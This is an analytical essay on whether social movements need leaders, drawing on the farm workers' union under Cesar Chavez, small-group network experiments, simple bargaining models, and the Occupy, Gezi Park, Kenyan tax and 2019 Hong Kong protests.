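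The comparison usefully holds the environment fixed, but it covers only three organisations, and Ganz worked for the winner. He also says that the study did not test any single variable. The reasoning may be circular, since anyone who knows which union won will tend to find its meetings more thoughtful. A better test, which the same union later provided, is whether a group that loses these three elements also loses its ability to win.

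### How the union lost its strategic capacity

By 1977 the UFW had more than 100 contracts, over 50,000 dues-paying members, and a state law that gave farm workers the right to choose a union by election. That February its board members expected a planning meeting, but Chavez took them to the compound of Synanon, a drug rehabilitation group, to learn "the Game", in which a dozen players took turns accusing one of the group of bad behaviour. For more than a year afterwards he required staff to play it every weekend, some after driving up to five hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Decisions of Long Ago Shape the Union Today*, which draws on the union's letters, minutes and tapes.

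The purges had already started. In December 1976 Chavez accused Nick Jones, who ran the boycott, of leading a communist conspiracy, and Jones resigned. In April 1977 a public meeting denounced and expelled volunteers for offences that ranged from smoking marijuana to betraying the union. When other staff asked why, a close aide told them that Chavez, unlike them, could see the whole picture.

The union lost people with every kind of knowledge it relied on. In 1978 the board sided with Chavez by one vote in a dispute over paying the lawyers, and most of the legal department left. In June of that year Eliseo Medina, a former farm worker whom many expected to succeed Chavez, reported that his organisers had won 13 elections and gained 3,030 members in three months. In September the board heard that the prospects for organising were grim, and Medina resigned. The Austin Chronicle's *The Tumultuous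 Years* (2000) lists chief lawyer Jerry Cohen, co-founder Gilbert Padilla and Ganz among those who resigned between 1978 and 1981, during a quarrel over whether headquarters should direct everything.

A dispute in August 1979 shows what the union was giving up. Lettuce and vegetable workers in the Salinas Valley wanted to extend a strike. Chavez, the union's president, told their leaders that the union had spent $2.8 million on it and was broke, and that a boycott would be slower but sure to win. The leaders argued with him for more than 90 minutes, and the workers went ahead with the strike. Within weeks growers began to settle for a starting wage of $5 an hour, medical benefits and paid union representatives elected by the workers. Luck played a part, because hot weather had hurried the harvest, but the field workers had still judged the growers' position better than Chavez had.

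In 1981 the Salinas leaders put forward candidates for a board that had no farm workers on it. Chavez used a procedural move at the convention to prevent a contested vote, and later dismissed elected representatives who had opposed him. A judge ruled in 1982 that he had no right to dismiss them, but by then the contracts were running out and many of the representatives had lost their jobs.

Motivation lasted longest of Ganz's three elements. Volunteers were still working for $5 a week plus board, and some put up with the purges because they believed strongly in the cause. The union lost knowledge and any safe way to tell Chavez that he was wrong. Concentrated authority can destroy the strategic capacity it is supposed to supply, because a leader who can dismiss anyone and treats disagreement as disloyalty soon hears only from people who agree.

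Frank Bardacke, a historian of the UFW who worked in the Salinas fields in the 1970s, thinks the fault was there from the start. He told Slaughter (2026) that the union had no local branches and that everyone in it owed their job to Chavez. If so, concentrated authority did not prevent the victories of 1966 and 1970. The union had internal argument as long as Chavez wanted it, but nobody could make him listen once he stopped. Bardacke still thinks good leaders are essential, provided they come out of democratic debate and do not serve for life.

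The same lack of checks may have protected Chavez from graver complaints. Even people harmed by a leader may hesitate to accuse him when he has come to stand for their cause. In March 2026 the New York Times published allegations that Chavez had sexually abused girls in the 1970s and raped Dolores Huerta, the union's co-founder, in the 1960s. Huerta, quoted by Michigan Public, said she had kept silent because she felt that speaking out would have hurt the movement.

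Huerta defends Chavez's conduct in the late 1970s as a response to insiders who thought they could run the union better, and Chavez had received death threats. Ganz was a party to the quarrel and had helped to force out Jones. Outside opposition also weakened the union. The growers fought back hard in the 1980s, and from 1983 California had a governor much friendlier to them. But the union had recovered from a severe setback before, after grape growers signed with the Teamsters instead in 1973 and the UFW lost most of its members. It responded with strikes and another boycott, helped to win the 1975 election law, and by 1977 had persuaded the Teamsters to leave the fields. After the purges it launched a third grape boycott, which ran from 1984 to 2000 and had little effect. This contrast fits Ganz's warning that a powerful organisation may not notice its loss of capacity until it meets a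 new challenge.

Research on other organisations supports this. In *Understanding Strategic Capacity In Constituency-Based Organizations*, Booth-Tobin, Munis and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies of businesses, unions and movements. They treat strategic capacity as a property of the group, warn against relying on one visionary, and find that broad participation in decisions helps an organisation learn. They also think somebody has to judge between competing ideas. A group can do all this without a single recognised head, but some people need the authority to settle arguments, which a leaderless movement finds hard to grant.

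### What opponents infer from a protest

Good strategy also depends on what opponents think a movement could do next. Tufekci distinguishes three capacities that matter to opponents. Narrative capacity is the ability to draw attention to an issue and persuade people to see it in the movement's terms. Disruptive capacity is the ability to interrupt normal business and keep doing so despite the backlash. Electoral or institutional capacity is the ability to cost politicians their seats or to force changes in institutions.

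A movement may have some of these capacities without the others. In early 2011 protesters in Cairo blocked Tahrir Square, one of the city's main squares, and could reach a worldwide audience, but Tufekci notes that they had little electoral capacity. They had come together very quickly, and many distrusted elections and representatives. ACT UP, an American group that campaigned on AIDS, combined the three better. It won attention with stunts such as throwing red paint at politicians, then lobbied officials and pressed the agencies that tested and approved medicines, while keeping open the option of further disruption.

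Officials cannot observe a movement's capacity directly, so they have to infer it from what the movement does. Tufekci borrows an idea from biology to explain this. A gazelle that sees a lion sometimes leaps high on the spot. The leap makes it easier to see, but only a strong animal can jump like that, so the lion does better to chase another. A signal is convincing when it would be hard to fake, so a march is good evidence of capacity if only a well-organised movement could have held it.

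The March on Washington of August 1963 showed a capacity to organise that was hard to fake. Preparations took six months. For the last two, hundreds of people worked on the march directly and met at the end of almost every day. Bayard Rustin, who ran the logistics, insisted on a $16,000 sound system and talked trade unions into paying for it, though marches usually hired one for $1,000 or $2,000. Someone sabotaged the system the night before, and the organisers got the government to send army technicians to rebuild it. Volunteers tracked buses on index cards and left mayonnaise out of the packed lunches in case it spoiled in the heat. Just before the march, the organisers negotiated over a speech by John Lewis, a student leader, that some thought too radical. Lewis rewrote it after personal appeals from A. Philip Randolph and Martin Luther King.

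Fifty years later, a man in Istanbul who had used Twitter only to read the news learned from it that police had burned protesters' tents in Gezi Park. He went to the nearby square after work that evening and found thousands of people. In 2011, four young Egyptians, only two of them in Cairo, used the Twitter account @TahrirSupplies to coordinate supplies for ten field hospitals in the city. They raised over $40,000 for eye surgery equipment in less than five hours, and their work probably saved lives. But a donor in another country could send money without meeting other donors, arguing with them or settling anything together.

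Tufekci uses the term "network internalities" for the trust, habit of delegating and practice in reaching decisions that groups gain when they do such work together. The name contrasts with economists' "externalities", which are side effects on outsiders. Even a dull task can have these benefits if people have to solve problems together to finish it. When supporters of the Montgomery boycott ran a car pool with 43 dispatch stations for a year, they learned how to raise money, handle disputes and respond when the city changed its tactics. Without such practice, Tufekci argues, networked movements are prone to tactical freeze, the inability to change course after their first rapid growth.

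A march of a given size is weaker evidence of capacity than it was in 1963, because organisers can now assemble one with much less preparation. This does not mean that the recent movements failed. Tufekci points out that the March on Washington came after years of organising, while Occupy began with its most famous protest, so the two events belong to different stages. Her account of what officials concluded in the 1950s and 1960s rests largely on inference from events, and officials then had other reasons to give way, including fear of how segregation looked abroad during the Cold War. Network internalities also explain why skill develops, but they do not show that it needs a leader. The 1963 march had famous leaders, but dozens of organisations had to agree to make it happen, and a leaderless group could in principle get the same practice in reaching agreement if it lasted long enough.

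### Experiments on groups with and without a hub

Real movements differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of having a central figure. Psychologists have tried to isolate it in the laboratory since around 1950 by controlling who can communicate with whom.

Harold Leavitt (1951) put 100 male students into groups of five. Each student received a card with five symbols, and the group passed written notes through slots to find the one symbol that appeared on every card. Leavitt tested four layouts: a star called the "wheel", in which all notes passed through the person at the hub; a ring called the "circle"; a chain; and a Y shape. Each group solved 15 problems.

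On their fastest correct attempt, wheel groups took an average of about 32 seconds and circle groups about 50. Over the last eight problems, circle groups made about 7.6 errors and wheel groups 0.6. But people in circles enjoyed the work more. Leavitt had appointed no leaders, but being the only person who could see all the information was enough to make somebody a leader. Afterwards, 23 of the 25 people in wheels named the person at the hub as the leader, while only 13 of the 25 in circles named anyone, and they did not agree on whom.

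The wheel's advantage depended on the task. Marvin Shaw compared layouts on harder problems, such as arithmetic with several steps, and reviewed many such experiments in 1964. Centralised groups were faster in 14 of 18 comparisons on simple problems, but decentralised groups were faster in all 18 on complex problems. Shaw attributed this to the hub becoming overloaded. One person can quickly collect five facts, but if the facts need working out, the person at the hub has to read, calculate and reply to everyone while the others wait.

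Josiah Macy, Lee Christie and Duncan Luce (1953) had groups find which plain-coloured marble their members had in common, then switched to mottled marbles that were hard to describe. All the groups struggled with the new marbles at first. The circles gradually agreed on names for them and made fewer mistakes, while the wheels went on making many, presumably because people on the rim could not compare descriptions with each other. Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon (1955) let groups discuss how to organise themselves between problems. Circles that settled on who would collect the information and who would pass it on became about as fast as wheels. Few circles managed to agree on this, but most groups in which everybody could write to everybody else did. A group can therefore create its own hub if its members can talk freely enough to choose one.

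These tasks had a correct answer, and everyone wanted to find it. Michael Kearns and colleagues (2009) studied people who wanted to agree but preferred different outcomes. They linked 36 people by computer and gave them one minute to settle on a single colour, red or blue. Each could see only the current choices of their neighbours in the network. Nobody earned anything unless all 36 matched, but some would earn more if the group chose red and others if it chose blue. The groups succeeded in 55 of 81 games.

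In 27 of those games, the researchers gave the best-connected positions to a minority who preferred the opposite colour to everyone else. The groups agreed in 24 of these games, always on the minority's colour. They agreed in 31 of the other 54. So a population with no leader can agree unanimously within a minute, but a few well-connected people may make agreement easier and get the outcome they prefer, much as Freeman would have predicted.

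Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) studied how groups search for good ideas rather than how they reach agreement. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 searched for the richest spot on a hidden map over 15 rounds. Each player could see the choices and scores of three others, so no one was a hub. People did better when they could see their neighbours' results than when they searched alone, because good finds spread. Groups also did better when the network passed information along quickly. Some earlier simulations had suggested the opposite, because fast networks led everyone to copy the first decent answer and stop looking.

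Together, the experiments suggest that a group can find and share good ideas without a centre, and may handle difficult or changing problems better that way. A hub helps most with simple tasks that someone has to coordinate quickly. But Mason and Watts's players did not have to agree on anything, since each kept their own score. A movement has to find a good plan and also get people who prefer other plans to carry it out.

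Experiments with small paid groups are better at showing how a mechanism works, such as the overloading of a hub, than how strong it is in a movement. The experimenter chose the goal, provided the motivation and fixed who could talk to whom, which are among the first things a movement has to work out for itself. Kearns's players had two options, both known in advance. Nobody faced arrest, suspected the others of being police informers or left in disgust, and a bad decision cost at most a few dollars. The groups also had only 5 to 36 people and worked together for minutes or hours, so the results are more informative about a committee of organisers than about a crowd of 100,000.

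For real movements, strategic capacity is easier to judge by what a group manages to do, and three tests are useful. The first is whether it can bargain, meaning that somebody can make or accept an offer that the members will honour. The second is whether it can change course, which requires noticing that a plan is failing, choosing another and bringing enough people along. The third is whether it can keep what it wins after the protests end. The farm workers changed course by adding a boycott to their strike, and then bargained with Schenley in 1966. They met the third test for a time with the 1975 election law and the contracts that followed, but by the mid-1980s they had lost most of those contracts.

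## Negotiating without anyone who can speak for the movement

To bargain with an employer, a government or an AI, a movement needs someone who can state its terms, accept or refuse an offer, and get the members to comply. When Schenley's lawyer telephoned Cesar Chavez in April 1966, the company knew whom to call and presumably expected that Chavez could end the boycott.

Stating terms is easier for a leaderless movement than accepting an offer or getting members to comply with it. Protesters in Hong Kong rallied behind five demands in 2019 without electing anyone to draw them up. Accepting an offer requires somebody to decide that meeting only some of the demands is enough. Getting members to comply is harder still, since it means sending home people who wanted more.

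### The commitment problem

In a commitment problem, a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep its part. Suppose a protest does a government 100 units of harm, counting lost trade, policing and embarrassment, and that this harm falls in proportion to the number of protesters. Granting the concession they want would do the government 40 units of harm. If a leader can send home 80 per cent of the protesters, the deal prevents 80 units of harm, so the government gains 40 and should accept. If nobody can send home more than 30 per cent, the same concession prevents at most 30 units, so the government would lose at least 10 and refuses.

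The protesters may want exactly the same thing in both cases, but the share who will stop once they get it differs. A concession that costs *c* is worth making if *s* × *P* > *c*, where *P* is the cost of the protest and *s* is the share of protesters who will stop. Here the share has to be above 40 per cent.

The government can make a concession without being certain that the person it is negotiating with has influence over the movement. Suppose there is a one in five chance that this person can send home 80 per cent of the participants, and that otherwise only 30 per cent will leave. The expected percentage who leave is then 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40, which is just enough to justify the concession. So a movement can bargain without a commander, provided that it has somebody whom enough people will probably follow.

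A concession can also encourage the people who stay. Sooyeon Kang, who co-wrote an article on mass protest republished by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), has studied governments that made concessions to leaderless movements and found that the movements went on to ask for more. In Lebanon, for instance, protesters who had won major economic changes then demanded an overhaul of the political system. If the 70 per cent who stay in the example put a fifth more pressure on the government, the total pressure falls only from 100 to 84. Kang's project was still under way, and a movement that wins a concession may have been growing anyway, but a government that fears this effect will want firmer assurances before it gives way.

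Protesters also face a commitment problem. Once they go home, they lose much of their power to hurt the government, so they have to trust it not to take back the concession.

### Occupy Wall Street

In July 2011 the Canadian magazine *Adbusters* called on people to occupy Wall Street on 17 September. A small left-wing party ran a first planning meeting on 2 August, but some people there disliked how scripted it was and left to hold their own. Several of them were anarchists, including the anthropologist David Graeber, as Hammond (2015) recounts in *The Anarchism of Occupy Wall Street*. The group decided to have no formal leaders and to make decisions by consensus in a general assembly open to anyone. Several hundred people then camped in Zuccotti Park for two months, and the assembly met daily.

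The assembly could reach consensus without everyone agreeing. Participants used hand signals to show what they thought of a proposal, and anyone with a fundamental objection could block it by crossing their arms. According to Graeber's *Some Remarks on Consensus* (2013), the assembly could then override the block by a two-thirds vote. The threshold seems to have risen by late October, when the Occupy Wall Street Structure Working Group's *OWS Structure Proposal* (2011) described a procedure like the assembly's in which 10 per cent of a meeting, or 30 people out of 300, could reject a proposal.

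Graeber describes an early meeting of about sixty people at which someone proposed holding the next meeting on a picket line with striking Verizon workers. One woman blocked the idea. The facilitator asked who else objected, and almost a third of the group did, so the proposal was dropped without a vote. Graeber found this exasperating, but later thought that a vote might have driven the objectors away for good. He imagines fifty strangers who meet to save a landmark, thirty of whom vote to lie down in front of the bulldozers. The other twenty have no reason to join them. A union can act on a majority vote because its members pay dues and accept its rules, and it can expel those who break them.

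Graeber meant this as a defence of consensus, but it also explains why an open assembly has such trouble getting people to comply. Consensus makes people in the meeting less likely to refuse to go along, but it doesn't bind those who stayed away, and at Zuccotti Park a different crowd came each night.

The assembly never said what would satisfy it. On 29 September it adopted a long list of grievances against corporations, but it rejected a proposal from the Demands Working Group that some occupiers had formed. Occupiers also declined to apply for permits or negotiate with the police, and many of them distrusted large donations. The most active occupiers chose this approach deliberately. Hammond cites a survey of 192 core organisers in which 39 per cent called themselves anarchists and another 33 per cent held anarchist ideas without using the name.

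Graeber (2011), in *Occupy's anarchist roots*, defended the refusal on principle. He argued that making a demand of the authorities recognises their legitimacy, or at least their power. Anarchists prefer direct action, which means acting as if the existing powers did not exist, for example by building a well or, like Gandhi, making salt in defiance of the law. The kitchens, clinics and assemblies in the park were meant to begin a different society. Having no formal leaders also left the authorities with nobody to co-opt or coerce. Graeber added a practical argument that dozens of attempts since the financial crash to start a national movement with leaders and lists of demands had all failed, while Occupy had spread across the country.

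The practical argument is a good one for recruitment, since people who would have quarrelled over a programme could all join a protest against inequality. It does not explain how such a protest could reach a settlement, but Graeber was not looking for one, so it would be unfair to judge Occupy only by its failure to make a deal with the banks or Congress. Occupy did, however, try to make a deal with its neighbours.

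The residents' main complaint was the drumming. On 13 October 2011 the borough president announced that Occupy had agreed to a Good Neighbor Policy, which limited drumming to two hours a day. As soon as he finished, an Occupy representative took the microphone to say that the group had not agreed on the drumming. The next day, other representatives said that the group had approved the policy but that they could not promise to enforce it, as Shapiro and Colvin (2011) report in *Occupy Wall Street Negotiations With Downtown Residents Failing*. Ro Sheffe, who had met the protesters many times for the local community board, found them reasonable and responsive, but nothing changed afterwards. The park's owners had also wanted a few days to negotiate, but Mayor Michael Bloomberg doubted that they could work out whom to negotiate with.

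Protesters met board members to discuss the noise, but the complaints continued. *The beat goes on at Occupy Wall Street* (Metro US) reports that residents then complained to a city councilwoman's office of eight hours of drumming on a Friday and eleven on the Saturday. The drummers wanted four hours, and on 24 October the assembly voted to allow this, according to DNAinfo (2011). The next day, Manhattan Community Board 1 (2011) voted 33 to 3 for a resolution that supported the right to protest but asked Occupy to limit the drumming to two hours.

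The talks had some effect. According to a statement quoted by the radio station KALW (2011), after the agreement the drumming fell from ten or more hours a day, but not to the four hours the drummers had accepted. The occupiers' representatives were much like the negotiator in the example who can send home only 30 per cent. The dispute also shows that the commitment problem can arise without a hostile opponent or high stakes. The board was sympathetic and many occupiers were also sick of the noise, yet the representatives could not hold the drummers to four hours.

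Occupiers in the Structure Working Group complained that the assembly took too long to make decisions, that nobody accounted for spending and that many of the people who did the daily work had stopped coming. By Hammond's account, the occupation had received over $700,000 in donations, and the assembly had no good way of managing the money. The working group proposed a "spokes council", in which each working group would choose one person, a spoke, to sit in an inner circle with the rest of the group behind. NYU Special Collections' *Handout for making a proposal to the General Assembly* explains how to bring proposals to either body, so the council evidently came into use.

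The council could not have supplied a negotiator, though. Under the proposal, spokes had no authority, changed at every meeting and could lose their place at any time. The assembly kept all decisions about how to represent Occupy as a whole. The council's designers wanted to run the kitchens and budgets better without creating leaders, and they deliberately left out the powers a negotiator needs.

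Occupy had informal leaders. *What Really Caused the Implosion of the Occupy Movement* (Marom, 2015) describes some of them meeting in a Manhattan apartment in October 2011, "at the shaky helm of a movement". But none of them held an office that would have let them accept an offer on the movement's behalf.

The occupiers might have had something to trade. Bloomberg had announced that the police would clear the park on 14 October, but thousands of supporters arrived at six that morning and the police called it off. A poll that week found that 67 per cent of the city's voters agreed with the protesters' views. That week was probably their best chance to ask for something in return for a smaller or quieter camp, though nobody knows whether the city would have offered anything. On 15 November the police came without warning in the middle of the night and dragged the occupiers out.

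Without the park, the movement could not keep its meetings going. Over the winter, fistfights broke out at them, the moderators and then the note-takers refused to attend, and finally the meetings stopped, as Barr (2012) reported in *1 year after encampment began, Occupy in disarray*. Members could still act together on a task that needed no common position. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in October 2012, Occupy Sandy recruited tens of thousands of volunteers for relief work.

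### What Occupy changed without a deal

Occupy's best claim to success is that it made Americans talk about inequality. Common Dreams (2012) published counts of the phrase "income inequality" in four large newspapers. The phrase appeared between 8 and 15 times a month from June to September 2011. The count rose to 44 in October, 52 in November and 64 in January, when 13 of the stories were about the president's State of the Union address. By March it had fallen to 16.

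These counts suggest that the effect faded within months of the eviction, but they track only one phrase. Gaby and Caren (2016), in *The Rise of Inequality*, analysed 7,024 articles from eight newspapers before, during and after the occupation. They found that Occupy increased coverage of inequality and shifted it towards subjects such as the minimum wage and the middle class. They also argue that a radical movement can prompt a surge of coverage but cannot control its content once others join in.

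Those other people did much of the later work. *How did inequality gain such prominence on the democratic party agenda?*, a 2021 study, found that organisations in the Democratic Party's coalition took up Occupy's message and pressed party leaders to adopt it. Hammond credits Occupy with helping to make possible Elizabeth Warren's election to the Senate, Bill de Blasio's as mayor of New York and several increases in the minimum wage. He also lists the Dodd–Frank Act on financial regulation, but Congress passed it in 2010, before Occupy began. The other results would have had causes besides Occupy, but the change in public debate is well documented. Occupy changed that debate without bargaining with anyone, and left politicians and established organisations to decide how to act on it.

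### Gezi Park: the government chooses whom to meet

The protesters who occupied Gezi Park in Istanbul in 2013 had a list of demands. On 5 June representatives of Taksim Solidarity, a coalition of professional associations, parties and civil society groups, took it to the deputy prime minister. They wanted the government to leave the park undeveloped, dismiss officials responsible for police violence, release detained protesters and lift bans on demonstrations. A week later Taksim Solidarity (2013) complained that it had received no answer.

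Its standing in the park was weak. Tufekci found about thirteen people at one of its meetings, although it nominally represented more than a hundred organisations. Many protesters told her that they did not feel bound by its decisions.

The government therefore chose whom to meet, and on 12 June Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan received a group of academics, artists and students. Their spokesperson said afterwards that many of them had first met each other that day, that they represented nobody and that they had no authority to negotiate, according to Yeşil Gazete's *Individual activists meet PM, urge dialogue*. The same day, Erdoğan told his interior minister to end the protests within 24 hours (Al-Monitor, 2013).

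The following night he met another delegation. Most of its members were actors and artists, but Reuters (2013) noted that two belonged to Taksim Solidarity. This time the government offered to leave the park alone until the courts had ruled on the project, and then to hold a plebiscite whatever the ruling, according to Bianet's *People Will Evaluate the Meeting's Results*. One of the actors urged the protesters to go home. Tayfun Kahraman of Taksim Solidarity would not accept or refuse the offer. Kahraman told the crowd the next day that only the people in the park could decide, and that the government had given no answer about the detainees or free expression in public squares, as Bianet also reported.

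The people in the park split into seven forums to decide, some with hundreds of people, and talked for about nine hours. But nobody had settled who could take part or how the forums would reach a joint decision, so they reached none. Individuals then made up their own minds. Some began to take down tents, some organisations wanted to declare victory and leave a single tent as a symbol, and others stayed. The next day Erdoğan told a party rally that the government had made its offer and the protesters should leave. A few hours later the police cleared the park.

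Tufekci argues that by not choosing representatives, the movement let the government choose them. She later heard from the government's side that having no counterpart had frustrated officials but had also let them shape events to their liking. The delegates could not have told Erdoğan what share of the protesters would leave, because they had no way of knowing.

Better representation might not have saved the talks. Some officials opposed any concession in case it encouraged more protests. The Turkish Medical Association counted about 2,000 people injured in a police operation on the night of 11 June, and some protesters thought the offer was a trick to empty the park before demolishing it. A leader with a full mandate would have struggled to persuade them otherwise. The park survived, at least for a time, which was what the protesters had first wanted, but they did not win the wider freedoms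 they later demanded. The ruling party won two major elections within a year.

### Kenya: a concession with nobody to bargain with

In Kenya in June 2024, the government gave way without any talks. On 25 June protesters against a bill to raise taxes broke into the grounds of parliament, and the police response that week was deadly. The next day President William Ruto announced that he would not sign the bill, as reported in GZERO Media's *Kenya's president does a 180 after deadly protests* (2024).

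The example above assumed that somebody had to send the protesters home, but a concession can be enough. If withdrawing the bill satisfies half of them, the government saves 50 and loses 40, and nobody has to sign an agreement on the protesters' behalf. This works best when the demand is simple and the government can meet it immediately and visibly. Everyone can see whether a president has signed a bill, for example, but no single quick act by the American government would have met Occupy's grievances as clearly.

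The Kenyan organisers who wrote the Journal of Democracy essay had reason to guard against co-optation. *Men and Women of Words* (Otieno, Kabala and colleagues) is a study of Bunge la Mwananchi, an older Kenyan grassroots movement, by members of the movement. It concludes that the authorities mostly left the movement's meeting places alone, partly because politicians and civil society organisations could divert the movement by co-opting people.

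Events after the bill's withdrawal support the organisers' case. Kenya's political elites reached a deal that eased tensions between politicians. But according to Brookings, many young activists saw it as another elite bargain in place of reform, and the protests continued. The politicians who gained from the deal could not end them. If the movement had had a recognised leader, the government might have offered that person a post too, which might have done more to end the protests.

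Suspicion of anyone who talks to the government makes it harder to buy people off, but it also discourages people who might negotiate honestly. Shakira Wafula, an activist, told K24 that people whom others treat as leaders often take the blame when something goes wrong, and spoke of being branded a sell-out. She also said that young Kenyans had never held one big meeting to deliberate together.

### What a concession without an agreement is worth

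Ruto had promised nothing about the following year. The government still had large debts to service, and in June 2025 he signed a new finance bill. He signed it hours after protests to mark the first anniversary, in which at least 16 people died, according to Amnesty International figures in West Africa Weekly's *Kenyan President Ruto Signs Finance Bill 2025 Into Law* (2025). It was a different bill, and one provision required employers to apply all the tax reliefs their workers were entitled to. In June 2026 parliament passed another by 122 votes to 40, according to The Star's *Big split after MPs pass tax law* (2026).

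Kenyans disagree about what remains of the victory. Kamau (2026), in *Tone-deaf Ruto reinstates tax measures Gen Z protested in 2024*, argues that the government has learned nothing, but grants that the latest bill contained few tax increases. Dawan Africa (2026) thinks the government has become more careful to protect ordinary households. According to Capital FM's *Ruto operationalises Finance Act 2026* (2026), Ruto says the law closes loopholes without imposing broad new taxes. These accounts are compatible if the government still means to raise the money but now looks for ways less likely to provoke protests.

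Such victories may not last, because a government has more reason to make a concession it can reverse. In the example, the government loses 40 from a permanent concession but may lose only 15 if it expects to reverse most of it within a year. The concession is then worth making even if only 30 per cent of the protesters go home. A movement that cannot bargain should therefore tend to win concessions that a government can grant alone and undo later. An agreement could have limited future taxes, and it would have left somebody with the standing to say that the government had broken it.

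Agreements can also fail to last, as happened to the California farm workers' union when the grape growers switched to the Teamsters. And a movement that can quickly bring crowds back to the streets gives a government some reason to keep an unwritten concession. Kenyan protesters did return to the streets in 2025, though people died and Ruto signed the bill anyway.

If nobody can speak for a movement, nobody can betray or surrender it, but nobody can make peace on its behalf either. Erdoğan could not end the Gezi protests by meeting actors, and Kenya's politicians could not end the protests there by sharing out power among themselves, because neither movement had leaders to win over. The Gezi delegates also could not end the protests by accepting a plebiscite, even if most people in the park would have settled for it.

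## Changing tactics and changing strategy: Hong Kong in 2019

A tactic is a way of acting, such as a march, a strike or a boycott. A strategy is a choice of aims, with some idea of how the tactics will achieve them and when to stop. On 12 June 2019 tens of thousands of people in Hong Kong surrounded the legislature to keep it from debating a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. Blocking the building was a tactic in a strategy of causing the government so much trouble over the bill that it would drop it. Protesters changed tactics when they later occupied the airport. When the government dropped the bill, they faced a strategic choice between going home and holding out for democratic elections.

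Tufekci's term "tactical freeze" covers the inability to change strategy as well as tactics. She defines it as the inability to "adjust tactics, negotiate demands, and push for tangible policy changes". A movement might be able to do one of these and not the others.

### How a movement gets stuck

The freeze begins with fast growth. An online call brings out thousands of people who have never worked together and who agree only on the slogan, demand or place that brought them out. When the situation eventually changes, somebody has to propose something new, but the members have no body whose decisions they accept. Many of them distrust parties and elections, and anyone who suggests a compromise may be accused of selling out. Many have also come to love the occupation for its own sake. So they go back to the founding tactic, the only one they have all accepted.

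Egypt is Tufekci's clearest example. For two years after the early 2011 uprising, activists kept trying to reoccupy Tahrir Square, though the crowds were never as large again. Many of the young activists boycotted the country's first elections. When Tufekci asked them what the way forward was, their answer nearly always involved Tahrir. The American civil rights movement, by contrast, went from a bus boycott to sit-ins, freedom rides and community-wide campaigns between 1955 and 1964, under leaders whose decisions people were willing to follow. Tufekci allows for exceptions, such as in Spain, where a small group broke away from the protest movement and founded a political party, Podemos, despite much resistance from inside the movement.

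### Why Hong Kong's protesters gave up visible leaders

Hong Kong's protesters had already tried a long occupation. The legal scholar Benny Tai and his colleagues spent 20 months planning to occupy roads in the financial district in support of democratic elections. When they began in September 2014, the police used tear gas, many more people joined, and the protest became the Umbrella Movement, which lasted 79 days. *Hong Kong's Summer of Uprising* (Lee, Yuen and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons why it won no concession on elections. After the first week, the authorities mostly stopped using force and waited for the disruption to annoy the public. Some occupiers wanted to escalate while the leaders insisted on non-violence, and the split between the camps at Admiralty and Mong Kok widened. Courts later convicted nine leading figures, four of whom went to prison for 8 to 16 months.

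The protesters of 2019 summed up what they had learned in two mottos. "No central stage" meant that no party or activist could represent everyone, so different groups could pursue their own tactics without first agreeing on a common position. "Be water", a phrase from the martial arts star Bruce Lee, meant that they should move around the city rather than defend a fixed site. The New Statesman noted that the prosecutions were another reason to avoid leaders, since the government could not imprison leaders it could not identify. In surveys at protests between mid-June and late July, 73.4 per cent of respondents agreed that leaderless protests were more effective than protests with leaders.

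The 2014 movement fits poorly with the idea that a lack of leaders causes tactical freeze. *From the square to the shopping mall* (2022) quotes Tufekci's judgement that the movement could grow quickly but could not respond effectively to the government's countermeasures. Yet people generally recognised the Hong Kong Federation of Students as one of its leaders, although the federation had not planned to lead it. The 2014 protesters got stuck in their camps despite having leaders of a sort, while the 2019 protesters kept moving even though they rejected leaders.

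### From a forum post to a protest

Many ideas started on LIHKG, a forum much like Reddit that accepted only users with a Hong Kong email address. Any registered user could propose an action, and others commented and voted on it. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that users reviewed what had worked after each protest and suggested changes. It also reported that the communication scholar Francis Lee likened the protests to open-source software, in which one person releases code and others build on it.

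The action of 12 June needed little formal preparation. According to the South China Morning Post's *‘Hong Kong Reddit’*, people online planned to surround the legislature and invited others to a "picnic" in a nearby park. Three days later the government suspended the bill. A law student told the newspaper that he checked LIHKG every 15 minutes and found it more tiring than work. Freeman had complained that informal groups favour people with time for all the meetings, and an online forum that never closes may favour them even more.

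The messaging app Telegram was better suited to decisions during a protest. It offered channels, where only a few administrators could post but anyone could subscribe, and groups, where every member could post. More than half of the messages in the most-cited channels reported where the police were. Large public groups debated and voted, and small private ones carried out particular jobs.

Albrecht, Blasco and colleagues (2021), in *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests*, interviewed 11 participants between December 2019 and July 2020. Interviewees described using LIHKG, mainly early on, to discuss and vote on broad strategy, and Telegram polls to decide the next move. Polls on where to go next often drew several thousand votes. One interviewee said polls worked best with a simple choice between two options. Even then, not everybody followed the winning option. Nobody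 knew who was voting, and the interviewees assumed the police were reading along, but they thought the crowd could act on a result before this mattered much.

A non-binding vote had been useless at Gezi Park, where the protesters needed a joint answer to the government's offer, but it is good enough for choosing between two shopping malls. If 60 per cent of a crowd go to one mall and 40 per cent to the other, the police have two protests to deal with, which may suit the protesters better than one. But if 60 per cent vote to stop protesting and the rest ignore the result, the protest continues with 40 per cent of its members.

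### Whether anyone was leading

Albrecht and colleagues concluded that the administrators of Telegram groups had become the leaders of these "leaderless" protests, though no interviewee said so directly. Administrators could delete messages and remove members, which became urgent when the police arrested someone and might get into their phone. They also arranged lifts to and from protest sites when public transport was too dangerous. An administrator checked each driver's licence details and matched the driver with a passenger. Passengers had to trust an administrator they had never met, and undercover police sometimes got past the checks, posed as drivers and arrested people. Most groups had several administrators, so if the police caught one, the others could cancel that person's powers.

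The sample is small and probably unusual. The researchers contacted more than 60 people, and many refused because they feared for their safety. Those who agreed spoke fluent English and may have known more than most about technology.

Urman, Ho and Katz (2021), in *Analyzing protest mobilization on Telegram*, looked for leaders in a different way. Starting from one prominent channel, they followed mentions from source to source and collected the full public histories of 1,806 channels and groups. They ranked these sources on two measures for each month from May to December 2019. A source scored highly as an "authority" if well-connected sources often cited it, and as a "hub" if it pointed readers to many authorities. The top sources changed from month to month, whereas a channel that led the protests should have stayed near the top. Channels serving a district or the whole city mattered more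 than those of parties, civic organisations and the media. Many messages on one leading channel carried a note saying that the channel was not a central stage and would not tell anyone what to do.

Until June 2019 the channels formed clusters that seldom cited one another, but in July the network became much more cohesive. In June, mostly minor channels had connected the most politically active cluster to the others, so an attacker who removed only the most prominent channels might have left many of those connections in place.

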